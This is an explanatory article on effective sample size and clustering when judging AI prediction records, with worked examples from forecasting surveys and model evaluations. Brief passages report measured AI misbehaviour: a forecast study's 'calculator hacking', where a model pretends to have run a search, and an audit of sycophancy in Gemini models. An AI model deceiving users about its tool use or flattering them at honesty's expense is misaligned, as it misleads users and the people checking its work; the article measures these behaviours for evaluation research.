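# Effective sample size of AI prediction records when predictions cluster by model generation

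## Why many correct predictions about one model are not many trials

The effective sample size of a set of observations is the number of independent observations that would estimate an average equally precisely. It is usually smaller than the actual number when the observations come in groups of similar members, such as pupils from the same school. Predictions about artificial intelligence are often grouped by model, because developers release few models and forecasters make many predictions about each. Anything unusual about a model tends to affect many of those predictions at once.

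Suppose a forecaster has a theory about how language models change as developers train them with more data and computing power. Before each of three successive models appears, the forecaster writes down ten predictions about it, such as a higher score on a mathematics test or fewer invented citations. All 30 come true. If these are 30 independent tests, each with an even chance of failure, luck would produce this record about once in a billion attempts, but if they amount to three tests, one per model, luck would produce it once in eight.

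A *prediction record* is a list of predictions that someone fixed before seeing the outcomes, each with its result. The *hit rate* is the share of those predictions that came true under the stated scoring rule. A *release* is one shipped model version, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A *generation* is the set of releases that share one main pretraining run, the long first stage of training that produces a base model. A *cluster* is a group of predictions that tend to be right or wrong together. In the invented record, each generation has one release, and its ten predictions form one cluster.

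The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The number of independent trials in the record depends on ρ in a way that follows from the variance of an average.

### From correlation to effective sample size

Score each hit as 1 and each miss as 0, and suppose that every result has the same variance σ². The variance of a sum equals the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. A cluster of m results has m variances and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair has covariance ρσ². Hence, for one cluster,

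Var(sum) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the record has k clusters that are independent of one another, it holds n = km predictions, and the variance of its total is k times as large. Dividing by n² turns the total into the hit rate:

Var(hit rate) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With n_eff independent trials the variance would be σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

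The expression in brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, by Kalton, Brick and Lê, credits the term to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who introduced it in 1965 for surveys that interview many households in a few places to save on travel. In the foreword to *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* by Kish, Groves and Krotki (1975), Maurice Kendall derives the formula in much the same way and notes that n people from a correlated cluster do not provide n times as much information as one person.

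The table below shows the formula's results for the invented record. The last column is for a forecaster who makes a hundred predictions about each generation instead of ten.

| ρ | Design effect, 10 per generation | n_eff of 30 predictions | n_eff of 300 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 15.8 | 27.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

At ρ = 0.3, the record is worth about eight trials. A moderate correlation reduces it this much because the ten results for each generation form 90 ordered pairs, which contribute 27 units of variance, compared with 10 from the results themselves. Extra predictions about the same generations add very little. As m grows, n_eff approaches k/ρ, so three generations at ρ = 0.3 can never yield more than ten effective trials, no matter how many predictions are made.

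Correlations within clusters in household surveys are mostly low. Kendall expects values between zero and 0.2 in practice, and Kalton and colleagues put age and sex near zero and some other variables at 0.03 to 0.05. Low values still matter in large clusters. In an example from Kish and colleagues, a correlation of 0.10 in clusters of 50 gives a design effect of 5.9. Some variables have very high correlations. Everyone in a village has the same access to its clinic, for example, so a second interview there adds no information about access. Predictions about an AI model could fall anywhere in this range. Ten predictions that all depend on whether the developer lengthened one stage of training resemble answers about clinic access, while the correlation among ten predictions about unrelated details of behaviour may be closer to that for age and sex.

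ρ is therefore specific to a kind of result, and a record that mixes several kinds may need several values. Real records also rarely have ten predictions per model. For unequal clusters, Kalton and colleagues replace m with a weighted average size, the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. Clusters of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 average 20 members, but their weighted average is 26, which raises the design effect from 1.95 to 2.25 at ρ = 0.05. One heavily studied model can therefore reduce a record's effective sample size more than the plain average suggests. A perfect record has no misses, so it contains no variation from which to estimate ρ, and the value must come from another source.

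### The same point in likelihoods

Many readers of a prediction record care more about whether it favours one theory over another than about the precision of its hit rate. The usual measure of this is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that the ratios for several results can be multiplied together if the results are independent given each hypothesis. The entry treats such independence as usual for distinct experiments, but it is a strong assumption for ten predictions about one model.

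Suppose the forecaster's theory gives each of ten predicted outcomes a probability of 0.9 and a rival theory gives each 0.5. One correct prediction has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If the outcomes are independent under both theories, ten correct predictions have a ratio of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Now suppose that under both theories a common factor makes all ten come true or fail together. The probability that all ten come true is then 0.9 under the forecaster's theory and 0.5 under the rival, so the ratio is 1.8, the same as for one correct prediction. If all thirty predictions about three independent generations are correct, the ratio is roughly 45 million when outcomes within each generation are independent and 5.8 when they come true or fail together.

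Independence has to hold under *each* hypothesis, and the mixed cases show why:

| Likelihood ratio for ten hits | Rival: outcomes independent | Rival: one common factor |
|---|---|---|
| Theory: outcomes independent | 357 | 0.70 |
| Theory: one common factor | 922 | 1.8 |

In the top right cell, each hit alone favours the theory, but all ten together slightly favour the rival. Ten independent events with probability 0.9 all occur only 35% of the time, while the rival's common factor occurs half the time. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, prove that diverse pieces of evidence can jointly confirm a hypothesis less than they do singly. They distinguish independence in materials and assumptions from independence in probability, and argue that philosophers have too often treated the first as enough. A mathematics test, a coding test and a test of honesty differ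 in content, but that alone does not make their results independent given a theory of how models improve.

The 922 in the bottom left cell is misleading in the opposite direction. Most of it comes from the rival hypothesis treating the results as independent, and hardly any from the theory correctly predicting their direction. A forecaster who computes the odds against luck as if ten properties of one model were ten coin tosses is comparing the theory with a view that few of its doubters hold.

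Partial dependence falls between these extremes. If, under both theories, a common factor determines all ten results with probability 0.3 and the results are otherwise independent, any two results have a correlation of 0.3. The probability of ten hits is then 0.514 on the theory and 0.151 on the rival, a ratio of 3.4. Under the design effect, ten hits count as 2.7 independent trials, and 1.8 raised to that power is 4.9. Effective sample size describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to a likelihood ratio, and here it somewhat overstates the evidence.

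### Correlated outcomes and correlated errors

Outcomes in a prediction record can be correlated, as when ten test scores all rise because the new model received more training. The forecaster's errors, the gaps between prediction and outcome, can also be correlated, but not necessarily to the same degree. A hit is a small error, so ρ in the formula for a hit rate should be the correlation among hits and misses. The correlation among raw scores can be a poor substitute.

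Changes in a model's test scores can be much more correlated than a forecaster's errors in predicting them. In a simple statistical model, each of ten scores changes by a common amount F, which depends on the extra training, plus a small amount specific to that test. If F has a variance of 9 and each test-specific amount has a variance of 1, the score changes have a correlation of 0.9. If a forecaster estimates F in advance with an error of variance 1, the prediction errors have a correlation of 0.5. With a perfect estimate of F, the errors would be uncorrelated because they would come only from the test-specific amounts.

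A theory that correctly explains the common factor F has still passed only one test of F per model generation, plus whatever separate tests the ten details provide. Each generation supplies one value of F. Ten scores measure that value more accurately than one score would, but they do not supply a second value. Counting ten trials because the theory has explained F and left only independent errors assumes what the record is supposed to establish, since whether the theory can predict F is the main thing in doubt.

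Predictions that share a method can also have correlated errors, even when their outcomes are not correlated. For example, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. The new model wrote the next reply in conversations from an earlier model's use, and the rate of misbehaviour in those replies was the forecast. For GPT-5.4, the paper made forecasts for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about the use of tools. The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2.

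Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to mismatches between the simulated setting and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect match, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one serving real users, which they have since fixed. Even if sexual content and tool deception rose and fell separately in the model, forecasts of both would still depend on that pipeline. A shared pipeline doesn't necessarily push every forecast in the same direction, and its errors partly cancelled errors from changes in what users asked. But 20 forecasts from one pipeline still test it less thoroughly than 20 independent trials would.

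A shared measuring instrument can have the opposite effect and make hits agree with one another. Stegenga and Menon give the example of the mesosome, a structure that cell biologists reported in bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. It appeared in samples prepared in several ways, under both light and electron microscopes. Most scientists later regarded it as an artefact, partly because of new methods of fixing bacteria. Such agreement among methods that share a doubtful assumption is called "pseudorobustness". In the OpenAI study, the same automated graders labelled both the simulated and the real conversations. Using the same graders is the right way to compare the two sets, but if they overlooked a behaviour in both, a forecast would still look accurate.

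### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists use the term pseudoreplication for counting such observations as separate trials. In *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, Hurlbert (1984) imagines a researcher testing whether maple leaves decay at different rates at depths of one metre and ten metres in a lake. The researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth, collects them after a month, and finds a statistically significant difference. The result is valid as a comparison of the two spots, but it doesn't support a claim about the two depths, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert regards the bags as measuring instruments and the locations as the experimental units. He found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 experimental studies, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

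Election forecasters face the same problem with states. *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election* (2020) checks a forecast of that year's US presidential vote against the results in each state. Most results fell inside the forecast's 95% intervals, but the post attributes this to luck, because all 50 would have been inside if Joe Biden had done a little better, and many would have fallen outside if he had done a little worse. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood likewise find that the many state forecasts add few effective observations to the handful of elections on record.

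In *GYROval*, a study of cultural values in twenty language models, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite both Hurlbert and Kish on the choice of unit, and argue that anyone who ranks models must treat each model as a cluster. The right unit for a prediction record also depends on the claim. Ten predictions about one model can be a reasonable sample of that model's behaviour, just as eight bags at one spot are a reasonable sample of that spot. The predictions become pseudoreplicates when the forecaster presents them as ten tests of a theory about models in general.

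## Deciding what counts as one trial

An analyst can choose the unit for a prediction record by stating the claim the record is meant to support, identifying the population the claim covers, and asking which members of that population the record has sampled. Making a claim about models outside the record means treating the models in it as a sample, even though nobody draws AI models at random.

A hypothetical record contains 60 predictions, ten about each of six releases. Developer A shipped four of the releases, two built on one base model and two on another. Developer B shipped the other two, each built on its own base model.

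| Claim | What the record samples | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster can predict how A's latest release behaves | Questions about that release | Up to 10 |
| The forecaster can predict A's models | A's generations | 2 |
| The forecaster can predict frontier models in general | Generations from several developers | At most 4, from 2 developers |

For the claim about A's latest release, the other 50 predictions hardly matter, and the ten count as ten trials only if they test ten different things. For the claim about A's models, 40 predictions are relevant, but they concern only two pretraining runs. If the claim were about A's later training stages, which differ between releases, the release would be the better unit and there would be four trials. Trials are hardest to count for the claim about frontier models, the most capable models of their time, because A and B may have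 copied each other's methods or adopted the same new one in the same year.

### How the sample arose

Economists face the same choice when they report a standard error, the usual measure of how much an estimate would vary from one sample to the next. A clustered standard error allows for correlation within groups, as the design effect does. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that the right level of clustering depends only on how researchers sampled their units and, where they compare treatments, on how they assigned those treatments. They reject the common habit of clustering whenever results within a group correlate because, in their view, such correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient to require clustering.

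One difficulty with relying on correlation is that results usually correlate in several ways at once, so correlation alone cannot determine what counts as one trial. In *When should you cluster standard errors?*, the World Bank economist David McKenzie imagines three referees reading the same study of wages and schooling. One wants the standard errors clustered by town, another by industry and another by age, since wages correlate within all three groupings. Results about AI models likewise correlate by developer, benchmark, month of release and grader.

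In a 2017 draft under the same title, Abadie, Athey and colleagues simulate a population of ten million people in 100 equal groups, with a treatment that raises the outcome by one point in half the groups and lowers it by one point in the rest. They draw 1% of the population at random and assign each person to treatment or not by coin toss. Over 10,000 repetitions, ordinary 95% intervals contain the true average effect, zero, 95% of the time. Clustered intervals are several times wider and contain it in every repetition. The extra width is unnecessary because every group is in the sample.

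If the population had consisted of 1,000 groups and the researchers had drawn 100 of them, the clustered intervals would have been right and the ordinary ones too narrow. The data would look the same either way, so the researcher has to know whether the claim covers groups outside the sample.

With AI models, it is often easy to tell whether a statement covers generations missing from the data. A statement about how well someone predicts A's models does if it includes the next generation, but not if it is limited to the two existing ones. The same 40 predictions support both statements, but the estimate is less precise when the next generation is included.

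Some claims fall between these cases. Abadie and colleagues show that if the sample contains a share q of the groups in the population, the correct variance is

q × (variance if every group is in the sample) + (1 − q) × (clustered variance).

Clustering can change the standard error a lot. "When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?" estimates the effect of college on earnings using data on 2.6 million people from the 2000 US census. The standard error is 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with clustering by state. The paper's own method, which accounts for the data including every state, gives 0.0035.

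The same weighting works for a hit rate. The earlier record had 30 predictions about three generations, with ρ = 0.3 and so a design effect of 3.7. If the claim covers all five generations a developer has released so far, the record includes three of the five, and q is 3/5. If the record included all five, only the variation within generations would remain, and the design effect would be 1 − ρ, or 0.7. The correct design effect is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 3.7 = 1.9, and the record counts as about 16 trials. For an open-ended claim about future generations, q is close to zero, so the full correction applies and the record counts as about eight trials, as before.

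On an older view, even a complete record is a sample, because each group received a random shock from an underlying process that could have produced other shocks. Supporters of this view would cluster by state even with every state in the data. Abadie and colleagues object that this requires a researcher to assume a structure for those shocks. Their objection seems right for claims about past models. But a forecaster with a theory of how models improve is making a claim about a process, one that would have yielded a somewhat different model if a training run had gone differently. The older view fits that kind of claim better, and in practice it has the same result as treating future generations as missing groups.

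When a record compares two forecasting methods, what counts as one trial depends on how the methods were assigned. If the forecaster applies both methods to every question, anything odd about a generation affects both, and much of it cancels in the comparison. If the forecaster switches methods from one generation to the next, the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the generation, and each generation counts as one trial. With only one generation per method, there is no usable comparison. McKenzie makes this point about studies that compare the two sides of a border, which have many people but only two clusters.

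So some records need no correction. A record needs none if the claim covers only the models in it and the questions are a random sample of those worth asking. The same is true if it has only one prediction per generation, since there are then no pairs of results within a generation to correlate. It is also true if the generations do not differ in how predictable they are, though three generations are too few to establish that. Correcting any of these records widens the interval for no reason. Abadie and colleagues warn against the advice to cluster at the highest level available.

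A forecaster can take only limited comfort from this, for two reasons. Forecasters choose their questions, often because their theory is relevant to them, so the questions are not a random sample. Also, the proofs in Abadie and colleagues assume many sampled clusters. Their argument identifies the unit, but it does not make a standard error trustworthy when there are only three clusters.

### A ledger for predictions

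Readers can choose what counts as one trial only if the record has enough detail to group its predictions in several ways. Eight columns are enough for most purposes: the prediction and its result, the date the forecaster finalised it, the model release that settled it, that release's base model, the developer, the benchmark or behaviour, the grader, and any cause that could make this result agree with others.

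The rows below come from *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. The group checked its forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). SWE-bench Verified tests how well models fix real software faults. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of coding task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given reliability (80% here).

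| Prediction and result | Date fixed | Release | Base model | Developer | Benchmark or behaviour | Grader | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 85% by mid-2025; best was 74.5% | April 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Unconfirmed | Anthropic | SWE-bench Verified | AI Futures Project | Training for coding |
| Time horizon on the published curve; 0.66 of that pace | April 2025 | Several | Several | Several | 80% time horizon | AI Futures Project, from METR data | Training for coding |
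| Yearly revenue rate of $18 billion; about $20 billion | April 2025 | None | None | OpenAI | Revenue | AI Futures Project | OpenAI's commercial growth |
| Valuation of $500 billion in June 2025; at that level in October | April 2025 | None | None | OpenAI | Valuation | AI Futures Project | OpenAI's commercial growth |
| Growth in the largest training run; probably none since GPT-4.5 | April 2025 | None | None | Leading companies | Training compute | AI Futures Project's estimate | Investment in compute |

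Even these five rows show why the columns are useful. Revenue and valuation came out on opposite sides of the forecast, but both depend on how well one company does. The two coding rows involve different tests but a similar cause. Forecasters in a separate 2025 survey also overestimated SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual score was 81%. Their error and the one in AI 2027 concern the same benchmark, so together they count as fewer than two independent tests of how fast AI improves.

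The grader column matters because graders disagree about facts as well as judgements. *Checking in on AI-2027*, another attempt to grade the scenario, credits Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% on SWE-bench Verified, while the AI Futures Project counts 74.5%. The forecast implied a gain of 13 points from a starting score of 72%. The actual gain was 62% of that by the first figure and 19% by the second. A ledger should therefore name the source of each score and, where possible, the test conditions. If one grader settles every row, as in the table, that grader's habits are another common cause of the scores.

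The time-horizon row shows why it is useful to record the exact forecast with its date. The curve that the AI Futures Project published contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as that curve predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model. The published curve belongs in the record because it was the forecast readers could check. The 1.04 figure can go in a note beside the row, since it is still relevant to whether the underlying model was any good.

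Entries in the base-model column will often be guesses. For instance, outsiders generally believe that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were built on the same base model, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

### How grouping changes the result

The AI Futures Project graded each quantitative prediction by its pace, where 100% means that the world moved as fast as the scenario and 50% means half as fast. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. When each prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. When the group combined the predictions within each category before combining the categories, it got between 58% and 66%, depending on the method.

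The design effect changes only the uncertainty around an average, but here the grouping has moved the average itself, because categories of different sizes had different results. Compute growth was mostly on schedule. If the seven compute predictions averaged exactly 1, the other eight must have averaged 0.53 to produce an overall mean of 0.75. Suppose those eight fell into four categories of two, each with that same average. Counting all five categories equally would then cut compute's weight from 47% to 20% and lower the overall pace to about 0.62, within the group's reported range.

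Which average is better depends partly on ρ. If every category had the same true pace, the most precise overall estimate would weight each category by its effective sample size, m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Seven compute predictions get a weight of 7 if ρ is 0, 2.5 if it is 0.3 and 1 if it is 1. Averaging individual predictions therefore amounts to assuming that results within a category are unrelated, and averaging the categories amounts to assuming that those results are identical. In the example above, a ρ of 0.3 gives a pace of 0.67.

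However, the categories probably do not share one true pace, so the weights also determine what the average means. The AI Futures Project defends its choice of weights by arguing that compute is less central to its forecasts, because it is mostly uncertain about what level of ability a given amount of compute will produce. That is a reasonable argument about importance, and it would hold even if the seven compute results were independent. But settling such arguments before the results arrive is safest, because afterwards forecasters can see which grouping makes their record look better. In this case, the group preferred the less flattering average and published both.

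The choice matters because the group uses the pace to adjust its forecasts. One forecast milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project calculated that this milestone would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, put the date at early 2028 for a pace of 60%.

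The August update also put the pace higher than before, at roughly 70% to 90%. But the group had changed the list of predictions since the previous grading. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, left out a prediction about China's largest computing budget because it lacked data, and split a single estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research into two, one for public models and one for internal models. Some of the rise may therefore come from these changes. Comparing only the predictions graded both times would separate their effect from a real change of pace.

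### Weighting questions that resolve together

Forecasting tournaments can handle questions with a common cause more simply, by giving them less weight. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran a contest for AI forecasting bots in the second quarter of 2025, with 348 questions on subjects from elections to sport. It gave some questions a weight between 0 and 1 in case their outcomes were correlated.

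The formula above suggests giving each of the m questions in a category such a weight, equal to 1/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Five questions that are certain to resolve alike would get 0.2 each and together count as one question. With ρ = 0.5, they would get a third each and count as 1.7. A forecaster could weight a record of AI predictions in the same way, provided they assign the weights before anyone knows the results. The weights prevent one event from dominating a score, but an interval calculated as if the weighted questions were independent still needs its own correction.

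Metaculus also asked ten professional forecasters to answer some of the questions, and gave each of those questions a weight of 1. On 93 shared questions, the best bots scored 20.0 points below the professionals (95% interval 11.4 to 28.6). Metaculus drew these questions at random from each week's bot questions, with some constraints on spacing, so by the reasoning of Abadie and colleagues the question is the right unit for a claim about this tournament. A claim that professionals outperform bots in general would need the quarter as its unit, because the bots, the professionals' experience and the types of question all changed over time. In the four quarters on record, the bots trailed by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points.

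### A correction at the wrong level

An author can cluster carefully and still choose a unit that does not match the claim. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) audited three generations of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. Eight model variants answered 350 prompts under three conditions, one with no added instructions and two with different kinds of instruction to resist false premises. With some repeated runs, this produced 8,830 responses, which an AI judge scored from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5.

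Keough points out that the responses are not independent, because each prompt recurs about 25 times. The intraclass correlation by prompt is 0.171, the design effect is 5.15, and the effective sample size is about 1,716. The published intervals are therefore about 2.3 times too narrow.

This correction is right for a claim about the average sycophancy of these eight variants on prompts of this kind. Such a claim generalises from 350 prompts to other prompts, so each prompt counts as one trial. Even 350 may be too high, because Keough wrote ten prompts for each of seven categories and had a language model produce the rest from those examples.

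Comparisons between the three generations need different treatment because every variant answered the same prompts. A prompt that invites flattery raises all their scores, so much of its effect cancels out when one generation's score is subtracted from another's. Keough therefore uses a test that pairs the results by prompt, and finds a probability of about 10⁻⁵³ that differences as large as those observed would arise by chance if the generations were equally sycophantic. With no added instructions, the average score was 1.90 for Gemini 2.0, 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 and 2.01 for Gemini 3.0. The three generations almost certainly differ on prompts like these, at least as this judge scores them.

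Keough also draws the broader conclusion that models become more capable without becoming more resistant to sycophancy, and suggests that this pattern probably extends beyond Gemini. The relevant units for that claim are generations, and the audit has three, all from one developer. Clustering by prompt does not correct for having so few generations or only one developer. Keough also finds that the correlation between sycophancy and poor truthfulness scores rises with each generation, from 0.30 to 0.41 to 0.50. Each figure is based on thousands of responses, but three values in random order would rise at each step one time in six.

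By a rough calculation, the effective sample size falls from 1,716 under the correction by prompt to about 62 when each model generation counts as one trial. Across all conditions, the three Gemini generations average 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48, and single responses have a standard deviation of 0.99. The variance among the three averages is about 0.048, so their mean has a variance of at least 0.016 as an estimate for Gemini generations at large. About 62 independent responses would give the same precision. This figure is unreliable because it depends on a variance estimated from three numbers.

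The eight variants come from only three generations, so they don't count as eight independent trials. They do provide some separate information about how a model's size affects sycophancy. Within Gemini 2.5, the Pro model averaged 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71, a gap more than half as large as the one between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5. Doubling the number of prompts to 700 would not increase the number of generations.

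## Measuring how strongly results within a generation move together

When predictions are grouped by model generation, the value of a prediction record depends largely on ρ, the correlation among hits and misses within a generation. If the record contains some misses, an analyst can estimate ρ from it by comparing how much hit rates differ between generations with how much they would differ by chance.

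### Estimating ρ from hits and misses

The usual method comes from the analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a set of results into a part between clusters and a part within them. Offorha, Walters and Jacques (2023), in *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF*, give the formulas for medical trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment. In a prediction record, let G be the number of generations and n the total number of predictions. Generation i has nᵢ predictions and a hit rate of pᵢ, and the overall hit rate is p. The calculation has four steps:

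1. Variation between generations: MSB = Σnᵢ(pᵢ − p)² / (G − 1)
2. Variation within generations: MSW = Σnᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (n − G)
3. Adjusted number of predictions per generation: n₀ = (n − Σnᵢ²/n) / (G − 1)
4. Correlation: ρ = (MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (n₀ − 1)MSW]

If results within a generation are unrelated, MSB and MSW estimate the same variance, so ρ is near zero. If some generations have only hits and the rest only misses, MSW is zero and ρ is 1.

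Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions about each of three generations and gets 9, 8 and 4 right, for an overall hit rate of 0.7. MSB is 10 × (0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3²)/2, or 0.70, and MSW is 10 × (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.24)/27, or 0.18. Each generation has ten predictions, so n₀ is 10 and ρ is 0.52/2.33, or 0.22. The design effect is then 3, and the 30 predictions count as ten independent trials. The same steps work for the sizes of forecast errors, such as those in OpenAI's forecasts for its GPT-5 series, if ordinary variances replace pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

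When generations differ in size, estimating ρ and calculating the design effect require different adjusted cluster sizes. For generations with 10, 10 and 40 predictions, the plain average is 20. The n₀ in step 3 is 15 and is used only to estimate ρ. The design effect uses the weighted average size from Kalton and colleagues, which is 30.

With so few generations, the estimate is very rough. If we treat the results as approximately normal, the 95% interval for ρ in the record with 9, 8 and 4 hits runs from about zero to 0.94. The effective sample size could therefore be anywhere from about three to 30. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* gives the same warning about medical trials with few clusters. Other estimators don't solve this problem. The software package *ICCbin* (Hossain and Chakraborty, 2026) offers 16 methods for binary results. One, the Fleiss–Cuzick estimator,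 gives 0.14 for this record instead of 0.22, a small difference compared with the width of the interval.

With binary data, the scale on which the correlation is reported can distort the answer more than the choice of estimator. Some software fits a logistic model, which describes the log-odds of a hit, and reports the correlation on that scale. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, which covers diabetes care in British general practices, found much larger values on the logistic scale than on the scale of proportions. In a record with a hit rate of about 87%, a logistic ρ of 0.23 corresponds to only about 0.11 on the scale of proportions, and the design effect for a hit rate uses the lower value.

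The difficulty of the predictions also affects the estimate of ρ. If a forecaster makes easy predictions about one generation and hard ones about the next, the hit rates will differ even when the results are otherwise unrelated, and the formula will count that difference as correlation. Where the forecaster stated probabilities, subtracting each probability from its result (1 or 0) before the calculation removes much of this effect. Otherwise, it helps to estimate ρ separately for easy and hard predictions.

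### Negative estimates

The formula gives a negative ρ whenever MSB is smaller than MSW. A record with 8, 7 and 6 hits has the same overall hit rate as before, but its MSB is 0.10 and its MSW is 0.23, so ρ is −0.06. Taken literally, this value would give a design effect of 0.47, and the 30 predictions would count as 64 independent trials.

A negative estimate is usually due to sampling error. By the same normal approximation, a record with ten predictions about each of three generations gives a negative estimate 62% of the time when the true ρ is zero, and 17% of the time when the true ρ is 0.3. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for sample size calculations*, a study of heart disease prevention in primary care, follows a common convention and sets negative estimates to zero. The ICCbin package does not report them.

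Of the usual ways to handle a negative estimate of ρ, setting it to zero makes a prediction record look strongest, because every prediction then counts as a full trial. With only three generations, it is safer to calculate the effective sample size for several plausible values of ρ, such as 0.1 and 0.3, and to publish the negative estimate next to the results. Anyone who later averages estimates from many records will need the negative ones, because replacing them with zeros would raise the average. *Meta-analytic pooling of intraclass correlation coefficient estimates* (Bhat and Beretvas, 2026) compared ways of averaging such estimates in simulations. Weights based on Fisher's transformation, which makes the distribution of correlations closer to normal, recovered the true value best under most conditions.

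The true ρ is sometimes negative. If five predictions each name a different developer as the leader on some benchmark, exactly one can come true, so a hit on one guarantees misses on the other four. The hit rate is then 20% for every generation, regardless of what the forecaster knows. The ledger should list these five as one prediction with five possible answers.

### The ceiling on effective sample size

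For G generations with m predictions each, dividing the top and bottom of the formula for n_eff by m gives

n_eff = Gm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = G / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

More predictions per generation reduce only the term (1 − ρ)/m, so n_eff can approach G/ρ but never exceed it. For three generations and a ρ of 0.3, that limit is 10. Doubling the predictions per generation from 10 to 20 adds 30 predictions but raises n_eff only from 8.1 to 9.0. Adding ten predictions about a fourth generation instead would raise it to 10.8, which is above the limit for three generations.

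By the same formula, a record's effective sample size reaches half its ceiling when m, the number of predictions per generation, equals (1 − ρ)/ρ, and 90% of its ceiling when m is nine times that. If ρ is 0.3, these points come at about 2 and 21 predictions per generation, so predictions beyond about 21 add little.

*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) uses the ceiling to test whether a study is feasible. Its example is a trial of support workers for new mothers, with 20 midwifery teams in each arm. Detecting a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50% with 80% power would take 385 women per arm if the trial assigned women individually. At a ρ of 0.005, 22 women per team are enough. At 0.07, no number of women per team is enough, because the trial would need at least 27 teams per arm (385 × 0.07) and has only 20.

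The equivalent test for a prediction record is whether G exceeds nρ, where n is the number of independent trials the forecaster wants to match. Matching 30 independent trials at a ρ of 0.3 requires at least ten generations. With ten generations, the forecaster needs 21 predictions about each, but with 15, four about each are enough.

Adding predictions can lower the effective sample size if too many of them are about one generation. Suppose a forecaster with ten predictions about each of three generations adds 30 more about the newest one. At a ρ of 0.3, the effective sample size of the plain hit rate falls from 8.1 to 6.2, because one generation now supplies two-thirds of the results. Weighting each generation by its own effective sample size instead raises the total to 8.6. The extra predictions do contain some information, but the plain hit rate gives the newest generation too much weight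 to benefit from it.

### The 2025 AI forecasting survey

A survey by the publication AI Digest shows how these formulas work on real data. In the survey, which opened in late 2024, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published an analysis of the results. On seven questions, respondents could add an 80% credible interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

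| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Valid intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 88% | 80.9% | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 132 | 76.5% |
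| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 111 | 57.7% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 111 | 73.0% |

About 702 of the 906 intervals, or 77.5%, contained the outcome. If the intervals were independent, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the shortfall from 80% would be 1.8 standard errors, which would suggest slight overconfidence. But every interval on a question is scored against the same outcome. The standard error calculated from the seven question averages is 4.1 points, so the shortfall is 0.6 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

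With questions as the clusters, the four steps give an MSB of 1.46, an MSW of 0.166 and a ρ of 0.057. This correlation is low, but Bhat and Beretvas point out that even a low correlation has a major effect in large clusters. Here the weighted average cluster has 131 intervals, so the design effect is 8.4 and the 906 intervals count as about 108 independent ones. With seven questions and this ρ, the effective sample size cannot exceed 123. If all 421 respondents had given an interval on every question, there would have been 2,947 intervals, but the effective sample size would have risen only to 118.

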